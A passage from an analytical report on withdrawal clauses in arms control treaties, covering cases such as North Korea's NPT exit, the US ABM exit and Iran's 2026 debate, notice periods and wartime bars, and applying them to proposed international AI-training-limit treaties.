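| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972), Article XV | The other party | Yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), Article XV | The other party | Yes |
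| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT, 1996), Article IX | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |

The ABM and INF treaties were originally agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, so a notice of withdrawal officially went only to the other party. Under the chemical weapons and test ban treaties, notice also goes to an executive council whose work includes suspected breaches. Such a council is better placed than most foreign ministries to assess a claim that another party cheated, which is what the United States claimed when it left the INF Treaty in 2019. None of the six clauses lets a recipient reject a notice.

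### Whether a stated reason can be inadequate

Lawyers agree that a departing state must act in good faith, but they disagree about what this requires. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* (Cohn, 1989) relies on the international lawyer Egon Schwelb. Schwelb accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself, but he insisted that it decide honestly, because he did not believe the parties had meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda* for an unlimited right to withdraw.

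Joyner accepts that a state must act in good faith when it withdraws, but thinks this only requires it to be sincere and not use the clause as a pretext. On this view, others may question or criticise the state's decision but cannot overrule it. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the clause also sets a standard, and that the parties and the Security Council can find a stated reason inadequate.

A test of sincerity and a test of adequacy catch different abuses. Suppose Arland leaves because Borovia has stopped buying its wheat, and its government sincerely believes this threatens the nation. Under Joyner's reading, the withdrawal would stand, while Bunn and Timerbaev could object that wheat has nothing to do with missiles. Now suppose Arland cites Borovia's 500 missiles but really wants to intimidate another party. The reason is adequate, but the withdrawal is in bad faith. To prove bad faith,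 the other nine parties would need to know what Arland's cabinet was thinking, and they are unlikely to find out.

The best argument for Bunn and Timerbaev's view comes from the drafting history. It is hard to see why negotiators would require a state to send the Security Council its reasons for withdrawing if nobody could judge them. But the negotiators knew of a draft that provided for a conference to assess the situation, and they did not restore that provision. The United States has also changed its position. In 2005 it called withdrawal from the NPT a sovereign right, which Bunn and Timerbaev think is inconsistent with what it had sought in the negotiations. In 2007 it conceded that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal, even if other countries find the reasons "frivolous or improper".

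The Security Council can still act, but its authority comes from the UN Charter, which lets it respond to threats to the peace. A withdrawal may be such a threat whatever the state's reasons, so the Council could restrain a state that had a good reason or leave alone one that had a bad reason. Joyner seems to be right that a poor reason does not keep a state in the treaty. Reasons still affect how other governments respond, and Nielsen and Simpson note that a specific statement of them allows a faster and more detailed diplomatic response. They also cite the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, who observed that a state obliged to state its grounds must at least have some.

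### North Korea's ten-year notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The inspectors concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and asked to see additional sites. North Korea refused. It gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after the agency's board backed the inspectors. It cited the inspectors' alleged bias and the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint American-South Korean military exercise.

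Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons. They consider the exercise neither extraordinary nor related to proliferation, because the two allies had held exercises many times before and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also consider the complaint about the inspectors unrelated to the treaty's subject, which is less convincing, since the inspectors were there because of the NPT. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, later objected that the state of war in Korea and the American nuclear arsenal both existed before North Korea joined the treaty.

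In April 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia jointly questioned whether North Korea's stated grounds for withdrawal were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, but did not rule on its reasons. Evans reports that two scholars later judged that no state had challenged the legality of the grounds. The April statement came close to such a challenge, but the three governments did not pursue it.

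On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It later called this a "moratorium", and in the meantime it claimed a unique status under the treaty that excused it from some inspections. This lasted until the end of 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors after the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret weapons programme. On 10 January 2003, North Korea ended the moratorium and declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because only one day of the notice period remained.

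The NPT has no provision for pausing the notice period for withdrawal. A state that revokes its notice and later decides to leave has to begin a new notice period. If states could pause the period instead, any party could give notice, suspend it at the last moment and remain one day from withdrawal for decades, leaving the other parties with almost no warning if it left.

North Korea's reasons for withdrawing raised a similar problem. In 2003 it complained that President George W. Bush had included it in his "axis of evil" and that the United States was preparing a pre-emptive attack. Bunn and Timerbaev observe that these complaints were not in the 1993 notice. North Korea therefore had to either rely on that notice and its original reasons, including a military exercise held ten years earlier, or cite the new reasons and give the other parties another three months' notice.

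Masahiko Asada, a legal scholar whose analysis Joyner and Evans largely follow, concludes that North Korea left on 10 April 2003, three months after its second announcement. He treats the notice requirements as duties whose breach might call for reparation, not as conditions for leaving. He compares them to the UN Charter's requirement that states report self-defence to the Security Council, since a state that fails to report has still acted in self-defence. This is hard to reconcile with Helfer's view that an exit which ignores the clause's conditions has no effect. A drafter can settle the matter by providing that a withdrawal takes effect only after a complete notice and a full, unbroken notice period, and that a party which suspends its notice must begin again.

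### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The events it cited were the end of the Soviet Union, the development of long-range missiles by several countries, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and to non-state groups. It said that some of those states and groups were prepared to use such weapons against the United States. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty, and it described the relationship between the two countries as cooperative.

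Critics faulted much of this. The legal writer E. K. Penney argued that the Soviet collapse had been extraordinary in 1991 but could not be a good-faith reason for withdrawing a decade later, though the newer threats might be. Ahlström complained that the notice described threats only in general terms, and he doubted that the spread of missiles was part of the subject matter of a treaty on missile defences. Evans answered that missile defences exist to stop missiles, which seems right. Joyner added that the United States cited no specific extraordinary event, only changes in the world over almost thirty years.

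Russia did not contest the legality of the US exit, but it did abandon START II, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that had not yet entered into force. Bunn and Timerbaev suggest that the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which replaced START II, was probably part of what Washington gave in return. Joyner treats Russia's silence as evidence that the departing state alone judges its reasons. It is some evidence, but Russia may have thought that arguing about the wording would gain it nothing.

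The threats cited in the American notice came from outside the treaty. A clause that allowed withdrawal only after another party breached the treaty would have kept the United States bound as long as Russia complied. Such a clause would not help Arland against Borovia either.

### Iran's debate in 2026

Iran has been an NPT party since 1970. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they began a new round of strikes on the country. A month later a lawmaker, Malek Shariati, announced an urgent bill to leave the treaty. The bill would also have repealed the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal and endorsed new partnerships on peaceful nuclear technology. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that Shariati cited the wording of Article X, and that supporters complained that international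 nuclear bodies had not condemned the attacks. Parliament had not met since the strikes began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026), so it was not in a position to pass the bill quickly.

Iranian lawmakers submitted another bill to leave the NPT in September, after the IAEA's board had voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection duties. The bill needed the Speaker's approval before any debate. Its sponsor argued that membership brought "nothing but losses", according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. That complaint is about the bargain as a whole, whereas a notice under Article X would need to name events. The same weekend, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not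 decided and that its choice would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026).

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to discuss withdrawal. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were already in the legislative system. He promised that parliament would act quickly once the leadership had decided, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

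Iran had still not given formal notice in late November. On the 23rd, Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that the government had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also found no information that Iran had sent a notification. In TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*, one lawmaker, Abolfazl Zohrevand, claimed that the strikes had already ended Iran's membership and that no announcement was needed. Article X does not allow this. A bill in parliament does not count as notice, and even a country under attack remains a party until it gives notice and the notice period ends.

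If Iran did leave, its stated reasons could be stronger than those of North Korea or the United States. In 2021, Evans thought American sanctions might justify withdrawal but doubted that they related to the treaty's subject. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites clearly does relate to it, and would probably satisfy even the stricter reading that Bunn and Timerbaev prefer.

Iran's motives would be easier to attack. Other governments could argue that it was leaving to escape the September referral, or that it was using the threat of exit to bargain. In the interview where he tied the decision to American behaviour, Rezaei also urged Washington to accept Iran's terms for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade. Article X provides no procedure for weighing a government's sound reason for withdrawing against a suspect motive.

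### Other ways to write the ground

Negotiators who dislike a self-judging clause could use a closed list of events, as in the 1962 draft. A false claim is then easier to expose, because other states can ask whether a listed event happened. Each party also knows which of its acts could lead others to withdraw. But a list embarrasses whichever country it is aimed at, as Gromyko objected, and it leaves out whatever the drafters did not imagine. The grounds discussed for the test ban would not obviously cover an air raid on a party's nuclear sites. Nigeria's proposal dealt with omissions by adding a general ground at the end, but a government with a poor reason would then use that one.

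A treaty could instead require a third party to confirm the event. If the Security Council had to approve each exit, any permanent member could keep another state in. The United States could block Iran, and Russia could have blocked the United States in 2002. If exits went ahead unless the Council forbade them, each permanent member could veto a prohibition on its own exit and leave at will. In 1993, the Council could not agree to compel North Korea to stay, because China would not support it. A court would avoid the veto, but it might take years, and governments are reluctant to show secret intelligence to foreign judges. A state that believed its survival was at stake would probably not wait for the judgment.

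The simplest alternative is to require notice but no reason, as many treaties on other subjects do. Under such a clause, the United States would not have had to present the Soviet collapse as grounds for leaving ten years after it happened. But if a party doesn't say why it is leaving, the others don't know what they could fix to keep it in. If Arland says it is leaving because of Borovia, the other nine can offer it missile defences or put pressure on Borovia.

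The wording would have made a real difference in the three cases:

| Ground for leaving | North Korea, 1993 | United States, 2001 | Iran, if it gives notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme-interests clause, self-judging | Allowed, unless the reasons were a pretext | Allowed | Allowed, unless the reasons were a pretext |
| Closed list modelled on the test ban talks | Not allowed: exercises and inspections are not on the list | Doubtful: outsiders were building missiles, not the defences that the treaty limited | Doubtful: the list does not mention attacks |
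| Approval by the Security Council | Very unlikely | Unlikely, since Russia could veto it | Very unlikely, since the United States could veto it |
| Notice without reasons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An arms treaty could also leave the decision to the departing state but require a better explanation. The notice would have to name a specific event, give its date, explain how it relates to the treaty and include whatever evidence the state was willing to share. A conference of the parties or a technical body could then report, before the notice period ended, on whether the event had happened. Arland could still leave if the report did not support its claim, but every other government would know that no one else could find the 500 missiles.

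## Setting the notice period

After Arland has sent its notice naming Borovia's 500 missiles, it must wait before it can leave. Under most arms treaties the wait is three to six months, and the cap and inspections stay in force throughout. The other nine parties can use the time to try to persuade Arland to stay. Inspectors can make a last full count, so that everyone knows what Arland had on the day it left. Defence ministries can start planning for a neighbour with 400 missiles, in case the talks fail.

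All of this is easier with more time, but a longer notice period puts Arland at greater risk. If Borovia is about to finish its missiles, Arland must spend each month of notice obeying a limit that Borovia does not. If the wait is too long, Arland will probably cheat, and the other parties will get no notice. The drafter therefore wants the longest period that a frightened government would still wait out.

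Peacock and colleagues point out that a notice period also sets a deadline for bargaining. A member leaving the European Union has two years to negotiate the terms of its exit. Britain gave notice in March 2017, needed several extensions and left in January 2020. An arms treaty could also allow extensions by agreement, though a state in a hurry to leave has little reason to agree to one.

### Notice periods in security treaties

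| Treaty and article | Notice period | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Article IV | 3 months | All other parties |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article XVI | 1 year | The depositary governments |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article X | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XIII | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council |
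| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Article XV | 6 months | The other party |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), Article XV | 6 months | The other party |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990), Article XIX | 150 days | The depositary and all other parties |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991), Article XVII | 6 months | The other party |
| Treaty on Open Skies (1992), Article XV | 6 months | A depositary and all other parties |
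| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | 90 days | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force), Article IX | 6 months | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |
| New START, a successor to START I (2010), Article XIV | 3 months | The other party |
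| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | 12 months | The depositary |

Under the Outer Space Treaty and the nuclear ban treaty, the notice period starts on the day the notice reaches the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records. This avoids disputes about when the last party was notified. The nuclear ban treaty also delays the exit of a state at war.

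Most of these periods are short by the standards of other treaties. Koremenos and Nau examined the notice periods of 86 agreements. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) places four months at the 28th percentile of that group, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. Finke's appendix lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X, which Joyner quotes, requires three. Among the 619 environmental agreements that Peacock and colleagues coded, about 34 per cent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less and about 2 per cent required more. The other 36 per cent or so stated no period. Twelve months is also the minimum under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

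The short notice periods are a little surprising. Koremenos and Nau found that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when their parties have an incentive to defect, because an early exit makes the treaty worth less to everyone who stays. Arms limits look like a clear example. Perhaps governments that were about to restrict their own defences cared more about being able to leave quickly than about keeping the others in.

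Weapons usually take years to build, which also gave treaty parties warning. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and first tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 and placed its first interceptor in a silo in Alaska two years later. But a state that prepares before its exit date can move much faster. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, on 2 August 2019 and tested such a missile 16 days later.

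A government has to accept for itself whatever notice period it asks of others. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, studied this dilemma in bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's firms when they invest in another. They coded 2,536 treaties for the number of years each would bind a state that gave notice the day after ratifying it. This measure combines the notice period with any opening period in which neither party may leave. Democratic investing countries tended to accept longer commitments the less democratic their partner was, and preferred to keep their own ability to leave when the partner was a democracy.

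The United States and China would face a similar choice in an AI treaty, with more at stake than a lawsuit from a foreign investor. Each would want the other to give long notice but would want to be able to leave quickly itself.

### The first American exit from the Paris Agreement

President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. Article 28 bars a party from giving notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for that party, and then requires a year's notice. The agreement had entered into force on 4 November 2016, so the earliest possible exit date was 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election that Trump lost. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days.

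Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the withdrawal's effect on the Paris Agreement. This is a fair description of American membership, but less so of American compliance. They report that the government said it would keep its commitments while it waited, but Trump had said in his original announcement that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that same day. The delay kept membership open to the next president but did much less for the climate in the meantime.

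The opening period also delays withdrawal only in a treaty's first years. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the Paris Agreement's three-year opening period had long expired, and the second withdrawal took effect twelve months later, before the next presidential election.

A four-year wait would probably work less well in an arms treaty than in the Paris Agreement, because no American government believed that staying in the Paris Agreement until 2020 put the country's survival at risk. If Arland had to wait four years while Borovia built 500 missiles, Arland would break the treaty. Even a government that serves out a long wait may still escape a particular duty. Canada gave a year's notice under the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, and its exit took effect about two weeks before the end of the period over which the protocol measured its emissions.

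### Domestic limits on withdrawal

Some governments must get domestic approval, or at least notify their legislature, before they can give notice of withdrawal. The Treaty on Open Skies, for example, lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A US defence law enacted in December 2019 required the secretaries of defense and state to notify Congress at least 120 days before the government gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

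The administration announced its withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and gave the other parties formal notice the next day, without first notifying Congress and waiting 120 days as the law required. The treaty's six-month notice period ended on 22 November, 59 days before Biden took office. If the administration had notified Congress on 22 May and waited, it could not have notified the other parties until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. Biden could have revoked the notice before then, though he might not have. He had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration decided against rejoining in May 2021, after Russia had announced that it was leaving too.

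In September 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the administration's decision, concluding that the 120-day rule unconstitutionally interfered with the president's authority over treaties. American courts have tended to stay out of such disputes. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a suit in which members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. A legislature that wants a delay needs some way to enforce it, such as control over money the government needs in order to withdraw.

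A South African court stopped a withdrawal during the notice period. In October 2016 the government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty requires a year's notice. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval first and ordered it to revoke the notice, which it did in March. If the treaty had required only three months' notice, South Africa would have left in January, before the court ruled.

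A treaty can give such courts some support by requiring each party to follow its own constitution when it withdraws, as the European Union's exit clause does. In an arms treaty, this is a problem because it slows some parties and not others. Suppose a treaty requires four months' notice, and US law requires the United States to wait 120 days before giving that notice. The United States would need about eight months to leave, while a rival with no such law would need four. Congress might reasonably hesitate to impose that extra delay on the United States.

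### Four months or twelve for an AI treaty

Two proposals for limiting AI development set very different notice periods. Both rely on a training limit, which caps the number of computing operations anyone may use to train a single AI model.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, recommends a notice period of four months. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, but that some states outside the treaty have a modest ability to develop advanced AI. In the case he considers representative, one of these states, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The parties need to be free to respond in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures he takes from the research group Epoch AI, while the fastest planned build for a site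 drawing a gigawatt would take twelve. He bases his recommendation on the shorter figure.

This reasoning assumes that the parties notice the construction site at once. If they find it after two months and give notice that day, they remain bound for two months after it opens. Finke also assumes that they cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up, and that construction does not get faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

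The notice period should also depend on the size of the training limit. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Under a much lower limit, an outsider could match the parties with a cluster small enough to fit in an existing building, perhaps within weeks. By his reasoning, the notice period would then have to be shorter than four months.

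The twelve-month proposal comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research organisation that thinks the world should halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper's model treaty, the MIRI draft, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

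Scher and colleagues worry mainly that a country will withdraw and race to build superintelligence, and that others might follow, so they want barriers to withdrawal. Article XV of their draft uses the familiar supreme-interests test, but a withdrawing state must notify the treaty's technical body twelve months in advance. During that year it must help the inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves, which includes giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the article does not require the state to say what extraordinary events led it to withdraw, or to notify the other parties directly. There is no obvious reason to drop these requirements.

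Whether a twelve-month notice period would leave the parties helpless against Finke's outsider depends on who the outsider is. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six. If China stayed outside the treaty, the United States could therefore lose its whole lead during a year's notice. If both countries joined, Scher and colleagues think the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so a party that spotted the danger early would have time to wait out the twelve months. These figures describe ordinary competition, however, and an outsider that bought or stole what it lacked might close the gap sooner.

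The MIRI draft also lets its parties sabotage or even attack an outsider's AI facilities as a last resort, so they have less need to leave and race. Parties to Finke's treaty have no dependable way to stop another state. A compromise of eight months' notice would satisfy neither proposal, because it could be too slow against a fast-building outsider and might leave too little time to remove a departing state's chips.

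### How quickly a departing state could pass the limit

A state that leaves an AI treaty with its chips in place can act on its freedom far sooner than one that has to build missiles. Computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose a withdrawing state has 100,000 of them and keeps them busy at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. Together they perform

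100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At that speed the state reaches 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours. It reaches 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, in about 29 days. Other clusters at the same rate of use would take longer or shorter in proportion:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
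|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Passing 10²⁴ operations would not be alarming in itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ to train. The later columns are more worrying, though better training methods keep raising what developers can achieve with the same amount of computing. A real project would also need data, engineers and some failed attempts, but unless the treaty forbids it, the state can do much of this preparation during the notice period and start the training run as soon as it leaves.

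The notice period therefore protects the other parties only if inspection and control of the chips continue until its last day. If the withdrawing state expels the inspectors two days early, it has time to perform almost seven times as many operations as the limit allows. If inspections stop when it gives notice, it can perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in four months or 1.2 × 10²⁷ in twelve. Without inspectors, a longer notice period helps a state that cheats, because it can train in secret for longer while the other parties keep obeying the limit.

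The state could use the notice period to move chips elsewhere, so watching the known data centres is not enough. The MIRI draft allows no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size would need five years to reach the training limit (first row of the table), but a larger hidden one would need less time. A drafter could require a full inventory of chips within days of the notice, and treat any unexplained loss or refusal of access as a breach that stops the notice period from running. The period should also have to run unbroken, to rule out a repeat of North Korea's one-day claim.

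The parties that stay also face a timing problem. If a second state gives notice a week after the first, it stays bound for a week longer, during which the first state's 100,000 chips can perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 24 times the limit. Fearing this, every party might rush to give notice as soon as one did. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, avoided this problem by letting one party's notice end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all five naval powers at the end of 1936.

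That solution is too drastic for a treaty meant to survive the loss of a member. A gentler rule would let any party that gives notice within, say, 60 days of the first leave on the same date. The other parties could then wait a few weeks to see whether the first state changed its mind, without delaying their own exit. The Treaty on Open Skies already requires a meeting at which parties could consider whether to leave. Its depositaries must convene all the parties between 30 and 60 days after a withdrawal notice to consider the withdrawal's effect on the treaty. They held such a conference in July 2020, and the other parties continued their observation flights.

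## Deciding what binds the parties in wartime

A notice period works best while the departing state is at peace. If Borovia attacks two months after Arland gives six months' notice, Arland must fight the next four months with 200 missiles or break the treaty. If Arland had not given notice before the attack, it would face that choice for at least six months.

Governments are most eager to leave an arms treaty once a war starts, yet some of these treaties exist mainly to restrain armies at war. A landmine ban that lapsed when war began would protect almost nobody, because armies lay most of their mines during wars. A cap on missiles, by contrast, is meant to make war less likely, so it has at least partly failed once war begins. Some negotiators have therefore barred parties at war from withdrawing, while others have regarded war as a good reason to withdraw.

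### What the treaties provide

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians. A party may denounce them on a year's notice. But if it gives notice during a conflict, the denunciation does not take effect until the parties have made peace and finished releasing and repatriating the people the conventions protect. Helfer cites this clause as an example of an exit date that depends on outside events.

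The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, bans anti-personnel landmines and requires six months' notice of withdrawal. A state that is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months run out remains bound until the conflict ends (Article 20(3), quoted in JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty*, 2025). Article 17 of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty has nearly the same rule, with twelve months' notice.

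The Geneva and Ottawa clauses are similar, but they differ on when a party must be at peace in order to leave. Suppose Arland gives notice in January and Borovia attacks in May. Under the Geneva wording, Arland leaves the following January even if the war is still going on, because it was at peace when it gave notice. Under the Ottawa wording, it has to stay, because it is at war when the six-month notice period ends in July. To leave while a war is going on, a party to the Ottawa Convention must therefore give notice at least six months before the fighting starts, and a party to the nuclear ban treaty at least a year before.

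Neither treaty defines armed conflict. Read literally, the rule keeps a state in the treaty whether it has been invaded or only has a few hundred soldiers in another country's civil war. The end of a war can also be hard to date. The Korean War stopped with an armistice in 1953, but the two sides never signed a peace treaty, so a restriction that lasts until peace could in theory have bound a party for more than seventy years.

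A second device is to word the duties so that they apply in all circumstances. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep chemical weapons. The Ottawa Convention copied the phrase word for word, as the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2025) points out. The phrase binds a state while it is a party but does not stop it from leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no wartime bar on exit, so a party at war could withdraw on 90 days' notice, although older rules against using chemical weapons would still apply to it. The Ottawa Convention does bar exit in wartime, and it also forbids reservations.

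| Treaty | Duties in wartime | May a party at war leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Written mainly for war | If it gave notice during the conflict, only after peace |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | No special rule | Yes, after 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Apply "under any circumstances" | Yes, after 90 days |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Apply "under any circumstances" | If at war when 6 months expire, only after the conflict |
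| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Apply "under any circumstances" | If at war when 6 months expire, only after the conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Apply "under any circumstances" | If at war when 12 months expire, only after the conflict |

### When the treaty does not mention war

Most arms limits contain neither device. Helfer notes that lawyers disagree about when war allows a state to suspend a treaty. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention deliberately leaves the matter open by providing that the Convention does not prejudge any question arising from an outbreak of hostilities between states.

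The International Law Commission tried to fill the gap in its *Draft Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (2011). The articles are not a treaty, and lawyers can argue over how far they reflect customary law. Under Article 3, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. If the treaty has its own rules for wartime, those apply. Otherwise, whether it continues depends on its subject, its purpose and the number of parties, and on the scale and length of the conflict. An annex lists kinds of treaty that normally continue, including those on the law of armed conflict, human rights and the environment, but it does not include arms control treaties.

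The most relevant provision for Arland is Article 14, which lets a state acting in lawful self-defence suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, as far as performing it is incompatible with that defence. Article 15 denies an aggressor any similar benefit. So if Borovia invaded, Arland would have a reasonable argument for suspending the cap without waiting out the notice period. Under the Commission's commentary, however, self-defence does not override treaties that states wrote to apply in armed conflict.

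### Five states leave while at peace

Russia's neighbours first seriously tested the wartime bars between 2024 and 2026. Lithuania acted before the others and became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets. Its parliament approved the exit in July 2024, the government gave notice in September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025.

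That same month, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025. *Statement by the 22MSP President*, by Ichikawa (2025), who presided over that year's meeting of the parties, notes that these were the first withdrawals in the convention's history. Finland gave notice on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. None of the five was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so the Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

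Article 20 of the mine ban treaty requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons in full but sets no test for them. In its notice, Estonia cited the "deteriorated security situation" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Lithuania cited a fundamental change in regional security since it joined in 2003 (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Its defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, spoke of a need to strengthen deterrence (China Daily, *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty*, 2025). Reuters reported that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose.

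Other governments complained but did little else. By December 2025, at least 22 parties had expressed deep concern, according to Human Rights Watch, as had the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. At their meeting in Geneva that month, the parties recorded their "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this was too weak.

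### Ukraine declares a suspension

By the summer of 2025, Ukraine had waited too long to follow them out of the Ottawa Convention, which it had ratified in 2005. It was in the fourth year of a full-scale Russian invasion, and under Article 20 any notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. Russia, which never joined the convention, had used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

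The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), written by two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry in a personal capacity, recounts how Ukraine came to suspend the treaty. President Volodymyr Zelensky's decree of 29 June referred to withdrawal, but the foreign ministry then settled on suspension, which the convention's Article 20 does not mention. Parliament passed the law on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour, and Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General on 18 July. According to an official note to the bill, Ukraine shared the convention's aims and meant to comply again once the military threat was over.

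The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces the notice, which is one sentence long. Ukraine announced that it had suspended the convention "as of July 17", a day before it notified anyone, and cited the Vienna Convention without naming an article. The bill relied on Article 62, the rule on changed circumstances. It argued that Ukraine had joined counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. It also argued that Ukraine could not have foreseen the invasion, and that the broken promise removed an essential basis of its consent. The note added that Russian leaders intended to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

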